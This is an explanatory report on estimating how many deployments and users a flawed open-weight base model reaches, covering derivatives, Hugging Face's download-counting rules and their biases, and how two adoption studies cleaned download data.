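# Estimating how many deployments and users a flawed base model reaches

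## What an estimate of reach has to measure

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces from a given input, for anyone to download. People who have the files can run the model on their own machines, modify it and pass it on. Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and the DeepSeek models are all open-weight. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, so the owner can count its users and replace it for all of them at once. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither. Because anyone with enough computing power can run such a model, "no central data source has the full picture" of where these models end up, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese open models.

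The gap matters most when somebody finds a defect. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organization Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, notes that nobody can retract weights after release, and that a corrected version helps only where people downstream install it. The remaining option is an *advisory*, a published or direct warning about what is flawed, who is affected and what to do. How urgent an advisory is, and how widely to send it, depends partly on the model's *reach*, the number of deployments and users of the flawed model and its affected offshoots. Both numbers matter because deployment operators have to act on the warning, while much of the harm may fall on users who have never heard of the model.

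Nobody keeps a register of how many deployments and users a flawed base model reaches, so estimates rely on a *proxy*, a figure that people can observe and use instead, such as a download count. The channels for warning developers are also weak. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that recipients rarely pass reports on, so a report may not reach every affected developer. They left the study of flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work.

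### From the developer to the user

A model's path usually starts at a hub, a website that stores model files and serves them to whoever asks. Hugging Face is the main one worldwide; ModelScope is another. What the developer uploads there is a *base model*: a released model whose weights others run directly or build on. (Researchers also use the term more narrowly, for a model that has had no training in following instructions. A finished chat model is a base model in the wider sense as soon as others build on it.)

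A *derivative* is a model that someone makes from a base model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the documentation for the description file that accompanies each model, recognizes four kinds:

- a fine-tune, which someone has trained further on new data;
- an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works on top of the original ones;
- a quantized version, which stores the weights with fewer bits each;
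- a merge, which combines the weights of two or more models.

Copies repackaged in another file format also belong on the list, at least for counting, because a copy with its own page collects its own downloads. The link from a derivative to its parent depends largely on the uploader, who can name the base model in the description file but may not do so.

Many people never download the developer's own files. The originals are often too large for ordinary computers, and intermediaries now compress and convert them. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found from Hugging Face's download logs that three such groups (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Among the most-downloaded models, 7% of downloads went to models that had been through two or more rounds of modification.

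To use the files, a person needs a runner, the program that loads the weights and computes the output. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) traces the history of one widely used runner, llama.cpp, from its start in 2023. Open models became practical on home computers through llama.cpp, largely because it supports quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At about 4 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights fits into ordinary memory. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular applications for running models locally, rely on llama.cpp. Ollama also has its own registry of models, and it counts each download from there as a *pull*, which Hugging Face's count doesn't include.

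Other people use the same model without having a copy of its files. Hosting companies run open models on their own servers and charge by the token, a unit of text often shorter than a word. Software companies build products on the hosted model or on a derivative of it.

In March 2026, for example, the code editor Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was derived from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a debugging tool, where the model's internal name contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor soon blocked this method. Its executives confirmed the connection, and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point and describes the further training. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built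 on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports Moonshot's statement that the integration went through the hosting company Fireworks AI under a commercial partnership.

Until the developer's discovery, Cursor's customers could not have learned from the launch that an advisory about Kimi K2.5 would concern them. This was an easy case because a contract linked the parties. A company that takes its weights from a hub needs no contract and may tell nobody which model it uses. Each party holds only part of the record. The hub logs file requests but cannot tell which of them led to the model being used. A host can count the tokens each customer uses but may not know how many people that customer serves. The product company knows its users and is often the only party that knows which model it gives them.

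A *deployment* is one running installation of a model that does work for someone, whether on a laptop or across a large service. A *user* is a person whose requests or data a deployment handles, whether or not that person knows it. A model that a programmer runs alone on a laptop is one deployment with one user, and a chatbot with a million customers may also be one deployment.

### Flaws in the model and bugs in the runner

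In this report, a *flaw* is a defect in a model's own behavior or weights, such as a tendency to write insecure code or a hidden trigger that somebody planted in training. A defect in the software that runs the model is a *bug*. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues use "flaw" more broadly, for any conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. Estimating reach requires the narrower definition because flaws and bugs affect different people.

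A bug in Ollama from the spring of 2026 illustrates the difference. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, describes how Ollama versions before 0.17.1 accepted the sizes a model file declared for its contents without checking them. An attacker could submit a file with false sizes and make the server read past the end of the memory set aside for the file. The leaked memory might include passwords for other services and the conversations of other people using the server at the time. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the bug likely affected over 300,000 servers.

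The bug affected everyone with an old version of Ollama, whichever model they ran, and updating Ollama fixed it. Among Ollama users, a flaw in, for example, a Qwen model would affect only those who run that model, but it would also affect people who run it in LM Studio, through a hosting company or inside a product. Updating Ollama would not fix the flaw for any of them. So the 300,000 figure, even if it is an accurate count of vulnerable servers, does not estimate the reach of any model. It would be equally wrong to estimate the reach of a runner bug from a model's download count.

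The people who can repair a model's weights are also mostly different from those who can repair the software that runs it. Lee and colleagues looked at 69 model families with at least five accepted code changes in llama.cpp and found that the median model owner had contributed none of the changes for its own family. Sometimes a software error ends up in the weights, as when a faulty conversion script writes wrong values into a repackaged derivative. The base model does not share that flaw, so the flaw reaches only as far as the derivative does.

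### From a count to a number of deployments

Nearly every proxy for deployments is a count of requests of some kind, and the same relation connects it to the number wanted. Let C be the count over some period and D the number of deployments. Let f be the share of deployments that fetch through the counted channel in that period, and r the average number of counted requests for each deployment that does. Then

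C = D × f × r

and therefore

D = C / (f × r).

Suppose a hub records 1,000,000 requests for a model in a month. If 40% of the model's deployments fetched it from that hub during the month (f = 0.4), and the hub received 50 requests for each of those deployments (r = 50), then the total number of deployments is D = 1,000,000 / (0.4 × 50) = 50,000.

What pushes f and r around is fairly well known. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, which tracks the adoption of about 1,500 open language models, list the main influences on Hugging Face's counts. Other channels such as ModelScope carry some of the traffic. An organization may download a model once to its own infrastructure and never return, and cloud services may keep copies of the weights for production use. All of this lowers f, especially over a short period, since a deployment that fetched its files last year and has run ever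 since adds nothing to this month's count. Automated test pipelines, bots and repeated pulls raise r. (How Hugging Face decides what counts as one download is a further matter, with rules of its own.)

In this formula, r is the number of requests in C per deployment, including requests that lead to no deployment. Many requests come from test pipelines that load a model, check that some other piece of software still works, and then discard the model. These requests raise r, which can be 50 even if most real deployments fetch the files once or twice.

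Estimating reach is therefore mostly a matter of estimating f and r, usually from thin evidence. The hub cannot measure f because it has no record of deployments that got their files elsewhere. The table shows how the example changes when either value could be ten times higher or lower than the first guess, with f capped at 1 because it is a share.

| f | r | Deployments (D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50 | 50,000 |
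| 0.4 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 500,000 |
| 0.04 | 50 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 50 | 20,000 |
| 0.04 | 500 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 0.04 | 5 | 5,000,000 |

Every row uses the same count of one million, yet the estimates of D range from 2,000 to 5,000,000. There is some reason to expect errors in f and r to compound, although they cancel in the row with 0.04 and 500. A large model that companies run from private copies will have a low f, because few of its deployments fetch in any given month, and a low r, because those that do fetch do so once. The true D will then be higher than the central guess. It will be lower for a small model that test pipelines load automatically, which will tend to have a high r and probably a high f too, since the pipelines' software and the people who use it fetch from the same default hub.

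If two models have the same f × r, the ratio of their counts equals the ratio of their deployments. That assumption may be close enough for two models of similar size, age and purpose. But Lambert and Brand note that automated traffic inflates the counts of small models in particular, so a comparison between a small model and a very large one is subject to the full uncertainty in the table.

### From deployments to affected users

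Two steps remain. The formula gives the deployments of one model with one counter, while a flaw in a base model may live on in its derivatives. If s is the share of derivative deployments in which the flaw persists, then

affected deployments = D(base) + s × D(derivatives).

If the base model has 50,000 deployments, as in the example, its derivatives have another 150,000, and s = 0.6, the total is 50,000 + 0.6 × 150,000 = 140,000. The share s has to be a share of deployments rather than of derivatives, because if the flaw survives in 90% of a model's derivatives but the most popular one is free of it, s could be far below 0.9. The two terms can also overlap, since someone who runs an adapter also needs the base weights and may be counted twice.

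An estimate of reach has to take s as given, because s comes from testing the derivatives and cannot be found by counting. It is not safe to assume that s is 1. *QuantiBias* (2026) notes that developers evaluate models at full precision, while people typically use quantized builds, which are often smaller by a factor of 3 to 14. In its experiments, standard tests of refusal and multiple-choice bias gave the same results before and after compression, and missed stereotypes that the models produced in free-form text. A derivative can therefore pass the usual tests and still differ from its parent in ways that matter, or share a defect with it that those tests miss. Fine-tuning also changes models, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety behavior.

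The last step is to estimate the number of users per deployment, and an average is close to useless here. Suppose that ten of the 140,000 affected deployments are services with 500,000 users each, and the rest are laptops and small servers with two users each. The average is about 38 users per deployment, which is far from the actual number for any of them. The ten services have 5,000,000 users, about 95% of the total, while the other 139,990 deployments have about 280,000. Overlooking one of the ten services therefore leaves out more users than overlooking all the laptops and small servers combined.

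A download count also represents large services less accurately than small ones, since a service with half a million users may have downloaded the weights once or received them from a host. A better way to estimate users is to list the biggest services known or suspected to run the model, add up their users, and use the formula only for the remaining small deployments. The total is still an upper limit on the number of people those deployments serve, because the same person may use several of them.

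## Hugging Face's download counter

Every model page on Hugging Face shows the number of downloads in the last 30 days. Programs can also request an all-time figure through the site's API. The two figures are easy to confuse, and according to a reply in *Model download statistics*, the API usually returns nothing for the all-time figure unless the program asks for it by name. Estimates of an open model's popularity often start from one of these numbers. Lambert and Brand, for example, track the all-time count over time as their main signal of adoption.

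*Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* (Friedman, 2026) reports that the 3,000 most-downloaded models on July 9, 2026 had 2.81 billion downloads over 30 days. The most downloaded, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. It had 255.4 million downloads, or about 99 every second. Software requesting the same files repeatedly is a likelier explanation for this count than 255 million new installations in a month.

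### Which requests count

A model's repository, the folder that holds its files on Hugging Face's Hub, may contain many weight files and the same weights in several formats. If every file counted, one person fetching one large model could add dozens of downloads. To avoid this, the Hub counts only requests for certain files, which Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* calls "query files". Hugging Face's servers do the counting, and the downloader's computer sends nothing extra.

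For a model without a special rule, the main query file is config.json, a small text file with the settings a program needs to load the weights. In October 2024 the documentation also listed config.yaml, hyperparams.yaml and meta.yaml. Hugging Face's *Integrate your library with the Hub*, a more recent guide for developers, adds params.json. The rest of the rule seems unchanged, since Friedman described it similarly in July 2026.

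The Hub counts a download each time a program requests a query file, such as config.json. It counts both GET requests, which ask for the file itself, and HEAD requests, which ask only for information about it, such as its size and version. Even a GET for config.json transfers only a few kilobytes, and the count doesn't show whether the program also downloaded the weights, which can run to hundreds of gigabytes for a large model.

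Many models are loaded and run by a particular library, whose developers can replace the default counting rule with their own. For models that use the nemo library, the Hub counts requests for any file ending in .nemo. The Hub supports dozens of libraries, and Hugging Face's *Libraries* links to the public file that lists them, so anyone can look up the rule for a given model. The integration guide warns developers not to count the same load more than once. If loading a model takes three files, a rule that counts all of them could triple the count of every model that uses the library. Such errors probably don't distort many of the largest counts, because two well-established libraries, Transformers and Sentence Transformers, accounted for 82% of the downloads in Friedman's sample.

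The Hub has a special rule for GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp. It counts requests for every .gguf file, because a single file can contain everything needed to run a model. A GGUF repository often offers one model at several levels of compression, so someone who copies a whole repository of 15 versions adds 15 downloads. Hugging Face acknowledges this double counting and notes that most people and applications fetch a single file. As the rule is worded, downloading a model so large that its GGUF version is split into five files would also add five downloads.

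The other special case is diffusers, a library for image generators and similar models. Its repositories split a model into components, each with its own weights in a subfolder. The Hub counts requests for model_index.json, which the library fetches, and for weight files at the top level of the repository, which users of graphical programs often download by hand. It doesn't count weight files in subfolders, because library users are already counted through their requests for model_index.json.

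A download of a GGUF file usually means that somebody fetched weights, while a download counted under the default rule may only mean that a program checked the settings file. Adding a base model's downloads to those of its GGUF versions therefore mixes two different measures.

Hugging Face counts dataset downloads differently from model downloads. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, all the files that one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes count as one download. Before September 2024, the Hub instead counted calls to a particular Python function, excluding those from Hugging Face's own automated tests on GitHub. The documentation for models mentions neither a time window nor an exclusion for such tests, so, as documented, two requests for config.json from the same computer one second apart count as two downloads.

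### Fresh containers and private copies

A program that has loaded a model once normally keeps the files in a local cache so that it doesn't have to fetch them again. Hugging Face's *Environment variables* explains that even if the cache holds the latest version of a file, the standard download function still sends the Hub a request to check for a newer one, unless HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 is set. Since every GET and HEAD request for a query file counts as a download, restarting a model can add to the count without transferring any weights. A reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* says that the cache prevents repeat counts, but by Hugging Face's own description it prevents repeat transfers of the weights and not the requests.

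Suppose a company runs a chatbot in containers, which are isolated copies of a program that start from a clean template and disappear when traffic falls. The company starts 200 containers a day, each with an empty cache, and each requests config.json once. This adds 200 × 30 = 6,000 downloads a month. The chatbot is only one deployment, so r, the number of counted requests per deployment, is 6,000.

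Now suppose that a hospital group copies the same weights once to its own storage and runs them from there on all its servers. The forum thread *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment* explains how to do this with vLLM, a program for serving language models, by downloading the files to a local folder, starting the program from that folder, and turning on the offline setting. The hospital group adds one download in the first month and none afterwards. If the chatbot has 300 users and the hospital's system handles the records of 30,000 patients, the chatbot reaches a hundredth as many people but produces 6,000 times as many downloads.

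Both figures assume one counted request per fetch, which may be too low. The download function requests a file's metadata before downloading it, so a container with an empty cache may send two requests for config.json. If the Hub counts both, the totals become 12,000 and 2. The five-minute rule for datasets wouldn't help much either. If the 200 containers start at regular intervals, 7.2 minutes apart, the rule would merge none of them. It would merge containers that start in a burst only if they share an IP address.

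An engineer could cut the chatbot's 6,000 downloads to almost none, without users noticing any difference, by storing the weights in the container image and turning on the offline setting. A fall in downloads after an advisory is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped using the flawed model.

The two companies also differ in how much they need the advisory. If the publisher puts corrected weights in the same repository, Hugging Face's software automatically fetches them the next time it loads the model, unless the operator has chosen to stay on an older version. The chatbot's new containers will therefore probably pick up the fix even if nobody at the company reads the advisory. The hospital group will keep running the flawed copy until someone replaces it. The count gives the most weight to deployments that may update automatically, and almost none to those whose operators need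 the advisory.

A zero on a model's page doesn't show that nobody runs the model. In the thread about zero downloads, the owner of two models reports that their counters stayed at zero for months, even though both repositories contained a config.json. The counts appeared after the owner wrote to Hugging Face's support team and removed a tag, "colpali". Presumably the tag had made the Hub apply a different library's rule. In *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, another owner reports that the Hub didn't count downloads made through direct links or through Hugging Face's own Python software. The owner then added a config.yaml unrelated to the model, and the Hub counted requests for that file.

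Hugging Face's own services have also added to the counts. In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, a user named jodiak asked why a private model they had never used showed 11 downloads. Hugging Face staff confirmed that the company's hosted inference service had loaded the model in the background, which raised the counter, and offered to look into excluding such requests.

### The June 2026 revisions

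An all-time download total should never fall, but several did in June 2026. The forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) begins with a report from a developer whose program recorded the all-time counts of popular models daily. The program recorded the following counts for three recent models.

| Model | June 8 | June 9 | June 13 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
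| Qwen3.5-4B | 19,704,972 | 19,329,213 | 18,001,904 | −8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11,183,510 | 11,018,594 | 10,782,371 | −3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,692,783 | 6,288,488 | 5,999,035 | −10.4% |

Qwen3.5-4B's download count fell by 1,703,068 in five days. Hugging Face's system probably removed more than that, because people and programs presumably kept downloading the model, and the new downloads would have offset part of the fall. The counts for all three models also kept falling after the first day, which doesn't look like a single correction applied at once. The developer had not deleted or renamed anything on the Hub that would explain the decline.

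Another participant listed possible causes, including the removal of bot traffic, a change in the query files and a fault in the system that adds up the counts, and concluded that outsiders could not tell which it was. A Hugging Face staff member, Wauplin, then replied that this was "a known issue" and that the team was working on it. By late July, the thread still contained no explanation or fix. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) lists several new features for June but nothing about download counts. "Known issue" suggests a fault more than a deliberate clean-up, but it does not show whether the higher or the lower figures were closer to the truth.

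The same thread lists earlier failures of the counter, including one in June 2025 that, according to staff, stopped both the monthly and the all-time figures from updating. In April 2026, models for a library called mflux showed zero downloads.

A 10% revision matters little to an estimate of reach, because the uncertainty in f and r can change the result a hundredfold. It distorts estimates of recent growth much more. Outsiders usually calculate a day's downloads by subtracting yesterday's total from today's, which gave negative numbers for these models. The participant who listed the causes recommends keeping the raw figures and recording any fall as a revision of the counter, with no estimate of new downloads for that day. An advisory that cites a download count should at least give the date its author read it.

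### A noisy variable, and a biased one

In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a post for Hugging Face's Data for Research group, yjernite explains that there is no single true download count, because what counts as a download depends on many choices. These include whether to treat GET and HEAD requests alike, what to do when a program already has the file in its cache, and whether to remove spam retroactively. Repositories with an unusual structure, such as one that packages an adapter with its base model, are also treated differently. yjernite advises researchers to treat the counts as a noisy variable and to account for this when presenting their findings.

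Hugging Face's guidance page, *HF Data for Research*, recommends the download counts for studying trends, making relative comparisons and following adoption over long periods. Hugging Face considers them less reliable for fine-grained rankings and absolute comparisons. The June figures fit this advice. Download totals for Qwen3.5-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both dropped by about a tenth, but the ratio of Qwen's downloads to DeepSeek's hardly changed, going from 2.94 to 3.00. Estimating how many deployments a flaw affects, however, requires an absolute number.

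"Noisy" also slightly understates the problem, because the errors are biases that vary with how people run a model. Averaging over a year would shrink random noise, but it would leave these errors as large as before, since the chatbot company would add 6,000 downloads every month and the hospital group would add none.

### What the publisher can see

On Hugging Face's paid Team and Enterprise plans, *Publisher Analytics* gives a model's publisher a graph for each repository and a file of daily download counts. Outsiders get only the current totals and have to save their own snapshots if they want a history. The daily counts still include the same person many times.

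Customers on the Enterprise Plus plan can buy, as an add-on, a much more detailed log with one line for every download-related request to their repositories. Each line gives the time, the request method (GET or HEAD, for example), a status code, the country and region, and the user agent, a short text that identifies the requesting program. It also contains a hash of the user's account, or of the IP address if the user was not logged in. A hash is a scrambled code that is always the same for a given account or address but that nobody can turn back into the original, so the publisher can count distinct requesters without learning who they are.

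With such a log, a publisher can estimate r instead of guessing it. Suppose a model gets 1,000,000 requests in a month, and the log shows that 600,000 of them came from 50 requesters that contact the Hub day and night. Those are probably test pipelines or services like the chatbot. The other 400,000 came from 80,000 requesters, about five each. The million downloads represent roughly 80,000 requesters, some of whom only tried the model once.

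The number of distinct requesters only approximates the number of deployments. Cloud machines often have no fixed address, so the chatbot's 200 daily containers could look like 200 requesters a day unless they all log in with the same account. An office whose computers share one address looks like a single requester. The log doesn't record which file was requested or how much data was sent, so it is hard to tell who fetched the weights. It covers only the publisher's own repositories, so other people's derivatives are missing. Private copies do not appear in it either, so f remains a guess.

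The publisher also can't use the log to send warnings, because the hashes are irreversible. Organizations that downloaded the model may not be able to check their exposure to the flaw through Hugging Face either. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* shows an organization's administrators how much data each member downloaded and when they last did so, but not which repositories the data came from. It keeps this data for only 90 days.

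The author of an advisory should therefore ask the publisher for summaries, which it can provide without handing over the log:

- Daily downloads of each affected repository since release, including any quantized versions that the publisher released itself. A sudden jump that persists may come from one large service or pipeline.
- The number of distinct accounts and addresses in the last 30 and 90 days, with GET and HEAD requests counted separately.
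- The share of requests that came from the 100 busiest requesters, and their user agents.
- Distinct requesters by country, which helps in choosing the languages of the advisory and the national agencies to contact.
- The dates of any changes to the repository's files, tags or library that may have changed what the Hub counts.
- The hosting companies and product makers with which the publisher has agreements, such as Moonshot's with Cursor through Fireworks AI.

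The second, third and fourth items require the Enterprise Plus log. Hugging Face has to set up the export for each customer, so a publisher that first asks for it after discovering a flaw may have no record of requests from the weeks after release, which matter most. Publishers without a paid plan can supply only the last two items and the public totals.

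## Two studies that cleaned the download record

Two teams have tried to clean Hugging Face's download counts so that they better reflect which models people adopt. Longpre and colleagues, four of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal logs for *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Lambert and Brand based *The ATOM Report* on public counts and on older data that Hugging Face gave them. Both teams mainly wanted to know which developers and countries lead, and some of their choices work better for that question than for a safety warning.

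### One download per user per day

Longpre and colleagues used logs from June 2020 to August 2025 and counted at most one download per user, per model, per day. If a user's program requests a model's config.json 200 times on a Tuesday, that adds one download, and a request on Wednesday adds another. The result is a count of user-days, so a person who loads a model every morning for a year adds 365, compared with 1 for a person who loads it once and then works offline. In a revised version of the paper, Longpre and colleagues defend counting repeat downloads on different days, arguing that they are often the strongest visible sign that somebody is still using a model.

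This rule greatly reduces the total. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025), an article in the site's community section, put the Hub's raw all-time total at 45.4 billion downloads on October 1, 2025. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion, about a twentieth of that. Their data end a month or so earlier, but this cannot explain much of the gap. Most raw downloads therefore seem to be repeat requests from users the Hub had already counted that day. The average of some 20 requests per user-day also suggests that r, the number of counted requests per deployment, is usually well above 1, though models differ greatly.

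The chatbot company from the previous section starts 200 fresh containers a day. Under the rule, its 6,000 monthly downloads become 30, provided that all the containers appear in the log as one user. The hospital group that copied the weights once still has 1. A ratio of 30 to 1 is much better than 6,000 to 1, but the hospital's system serves a hundred times as many people as the chatbot. The rule also gives the chatbot the same count as a hobbyist who starts the same model on a laptop every day.

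Longpre and colleagues then dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 of the Hub's 1.88 million models and 97.6% of the downloads. The million or so discarded models averaged only about 50 downloads each, so the cut hardly affects any total. It could still matter for a particular flaw, because a company may build a product on a derivative that almost nobody else has downloaded. Anyone tracing a flaw through a model's derivatives should therefore include the rarely downloaded ones.

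Downloads are concentrated, but less than Hugging Face's widely read spring review of open source (2026) suggests. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, and the resulting 2,875 different models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face attributes that 49.6% to only 200 models, apparently because it misread the sampling method. Someone testing the most popular models for flaws in advance would need to test nearly 3,000 to cover about half of all downloads.

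The data also omit any model that its developer had deleted or made private before the team collected them. This gap matters more for flawed models than for others, because taking a model down is an obvious response to a serious flaw. Existing copies keep running after the model is taken down, but any record compiled this way later will leave it out. The developer should therefore save the download history before deleting the page.

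### Counting only a model's first year

Even after these steps, Longpre and colleagues found the pre-2023 models' share of downloads implausibly large. They blamed outdated software that keeps loading old models without doing anything useful with them. Their main results therefore use a "Rolling Window Filter", which counts a download only if it took place within a year of the model's creation.

Their example is OPT-125M, a very small language model that Meta released in 2022. Few people have a reason to use it today, but the automated tests of vLLM, a program for serving language models, routinely downloaded it because it loads in seconds. According to *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026), vLLM's developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, or 64 a day. If the tests for each merged change downloaded a model once, they would add 1,918 raw downloads in a month without a single deployment.

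The OPT-125M example shows that this kind of noise exists, but it is weak evidence for discarding the later downloads of every model. The daily rule already removes much of the noise, since it would reduce those 1,918 downloads to 30 if the log recognized the tests as one user. That leaves the one-year filter to remove the combined traffic of many separate pipelines, and one example cannot show how much of the traffic to old models comes from them.

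The revised paper also tests the filter by shortening the one-year limit to six months, and by removing it. With the six-month limit, the main trends stay the same and become sharper. Without any limit, older models such as BERT, a Google model from 2018 that helps software classify and search text, stay prominent in recent years. Longpre and colleagues consider this consistent with automated loading. It is equally consistent with people still using BERT, which does a routine job well enough that a company may see no reason to replace it. The test shows that the trends don't depend on the exact limit, but it doesn't show whether downloads of older models come from automated loading or continued use.

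This distinction matters for a safety warning. The community article's list of the 50 most-downloaded publishers includes Emily Alsentzer, a researcher known for Bio_ClinicalBERT, a model for clinical text. She has published no new models since 2020. Some of the current downloads of Bio_ClinicalBERT may come from test pipelines and others from software that processes patient records. The filter discards both, so if someone found a flaw in the model tomorrow, its filtered count for this month would be zero no matter how many hospitals used it.

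The same would happen with much younger models. Suppose a developer releases a model in February 2025 and researchers discover its hidden trigger in December 2026. The filtered record stops in February 2026, ten months before anybody needs it. The products still running the model by then probably get the least attention from their owners, who are therefore most in need of a direct warning.

The filter also lets some noise through. A small new model can become widely used in test pipelines within weeks, and that traffic falls within its first year. Hugging Face did not record creation dates for models from before 2022, so the filter has no true starting point for them. This may be why bert-base-uncased, the standard version of BERT, still shares first place in the filtered all-time ranking, with 2.9% of downloads.

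An estimate of reach should therefore keep the daily rule and leave out the age limit. A publisher with a request log can look for robots directly. Without a log, it is safer to keep the old downloads and assume a wide range for r.

### The ATOM Report and its change of method

Lambert and Brand cover far fewer models, about 1,500, but selected them by hand. Their list contains the prominent open language models released since ChatGPT and excludes image generators and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for comparison. BERT and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the Hub's most-downloaded model, therefore don't distort the totals.

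Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand historical download figures for six leading developers, covering November 2023 to July 10, 2025. Since early July 2025, their own program has recorded the all-time download count of every public model daily. They cleaned the older data by looking for days with abnormal numbers of downloads, using the interquartile range, which is the distance between the value that a quarter of the days fall below and the value that a quarter exceed. If a model has fewer than 8,000 downloads on a quarter of its days and more than 12,000 on another quarter, the interquartile range is 4,000. They chose a multiplier of 2.5, so under the usual method any day above 12,000 + 2.5 × 4,000 = 22,000 downloads is an outlier.

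This method removes sudden spikes, such as a broken script that fetches a model 90,000 times in one afternoon. It doesn't remove downloads from a test pipeline that fetches the model 3,000 times every day, because those are part of the normal level. All of the chatbot company's 6,000 monthly downloads would stay in the count. The method may also remove real installations, such as when a large company installs a model on thousands of machines in one day.

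From August 2025 onward, Lambert and Brand add the monthly increases in the public counts to the older total without filtering them. In their data, Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads just before this change, in late July 2025. The lead grew from 23 million at the start of August to 428 million by March 2026, when Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models 723 million. Almost all of the lead therefore comes from the unfiltered months. The lead is unlikely to be an artifact, since Alibaba's Qwen also accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, but some of the acceleration may reflect the end of the filtering.

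Unfiltered data also include any errors in the public counter. Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* describes a dashboard that now updates the report's main data daily. If the dashboard still uses simple differences between totals, the falling counts that developers reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* would appear as slow growth in June 2026.

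Lambert and Brand acknowledge that download counts miss use through private copies and other hubs, and that bots and test pipelines inflate the counts. They add that pipelines may download a small model with an unusual architecture especially often, because it can stand in for every later model built the same way. Even so, they find that all the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. This correlation supports their broad trends more than it supports the figure for any one model.

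*The ATOM Report* also defines a download differently from Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand count any HTTP request to the endpoint that hosts the model files, while Hugging Face says it counts only requests for the query files, which for most models means config.json. If a large model's weights come in 100 files, one complete download would add at least 100 to the count under Lambert and Brand's definition and perhaps one or two under Hugging Face's. Their numbers come from Hugging Face's own counter, so Hugging Face's rule presumably applies to them anyway. The revised Longpre paper has a similar problem. It presents the daily rule as the way Hugging Face reports downloads in general, but Hugging Face tells publishers that their download figures are "not deduplicated by user", and the twentyfold gap between the totals suggests that the public figures aren't either.

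The effect of cleaning is clearest where the two studies disagree, on whether DeepSeek or Qwen has more downloads. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Longpre and colleagues give DeepSeek 9.6% of downloads, about twice Qwen's 4.6%. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen had 325.4 million cumulative downloads in September 2025, at least two and a half times DeepSeek's total, which had reached only 128.2 million by January 2026. The studies don't cover exactly the same models, and Lambert and Brand's totals include Qwen models from before August 2024. But much of the reversal probably comes from repeated requests for Qwen's many small models, which Longpre and colleagues' daily rule removes and Lambert and Brand's spike filter does not.

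### Small models and the Relative Adoption Metric

Small models dominate almost any ranking by downloads. The table shows the most-downloaded and tenth-most-downloaded language models in each of Lambert and Brand's size classes on May 23, 2026. Sizes are in billions of parameters (weights).

| Size | Most downloaded | Downloads | Tenth place | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Qwen3-0.6B | 108M | Florence-2-base | 11.8M |
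| 1–5 | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 206.8M | Qwen3-1.7B | 39.4M |
| 7–9 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152.4M | Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 30.2M |
| 10–50 | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3M | Llama-2-13b-chat-hf | 15.5M |
| 50–100 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 21.6M | Meta-Llama-3-70B | 3.4M |
| 100–250 | gpt-oss-120b | 37.8M | Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking | 3.5M |
| Over 250 | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8M | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 3.8M |

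Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. The smaller model is cheaper to run and easier to build into automated tests, which load it repeatedly. Small models as a group also dominate downloads partly because developers release far more of them, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)*. When he compared only the ten most popular models in each size range, the typical model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had about four times as many downloads as one with more than 100 billion.

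Repeated requests explain some of the remaining difference, but probably not all of it. In the raw counts of the 50 most-downloaded publishers, 86% of downloads went to models with fewer than 500 million parameters. In their cleaned data for 2025, Longpre and colleagues found that the median downloaded model had 406 million parameters, so about half of the downloads went to smaller models. The periods and samples differ, but the comparison suggests that small models would get the most downloads even without automated downloads.

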